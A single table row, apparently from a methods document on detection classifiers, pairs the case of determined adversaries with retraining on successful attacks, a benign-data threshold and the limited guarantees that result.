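| Determined adversaries | Classifier retrained on successful attacks, with a second score that uses different evidence | Threshold from protected benign data that includes harmless lookalikes | A false-positive bound for ordinary benign use, and a detection rate only against the attacks tried |
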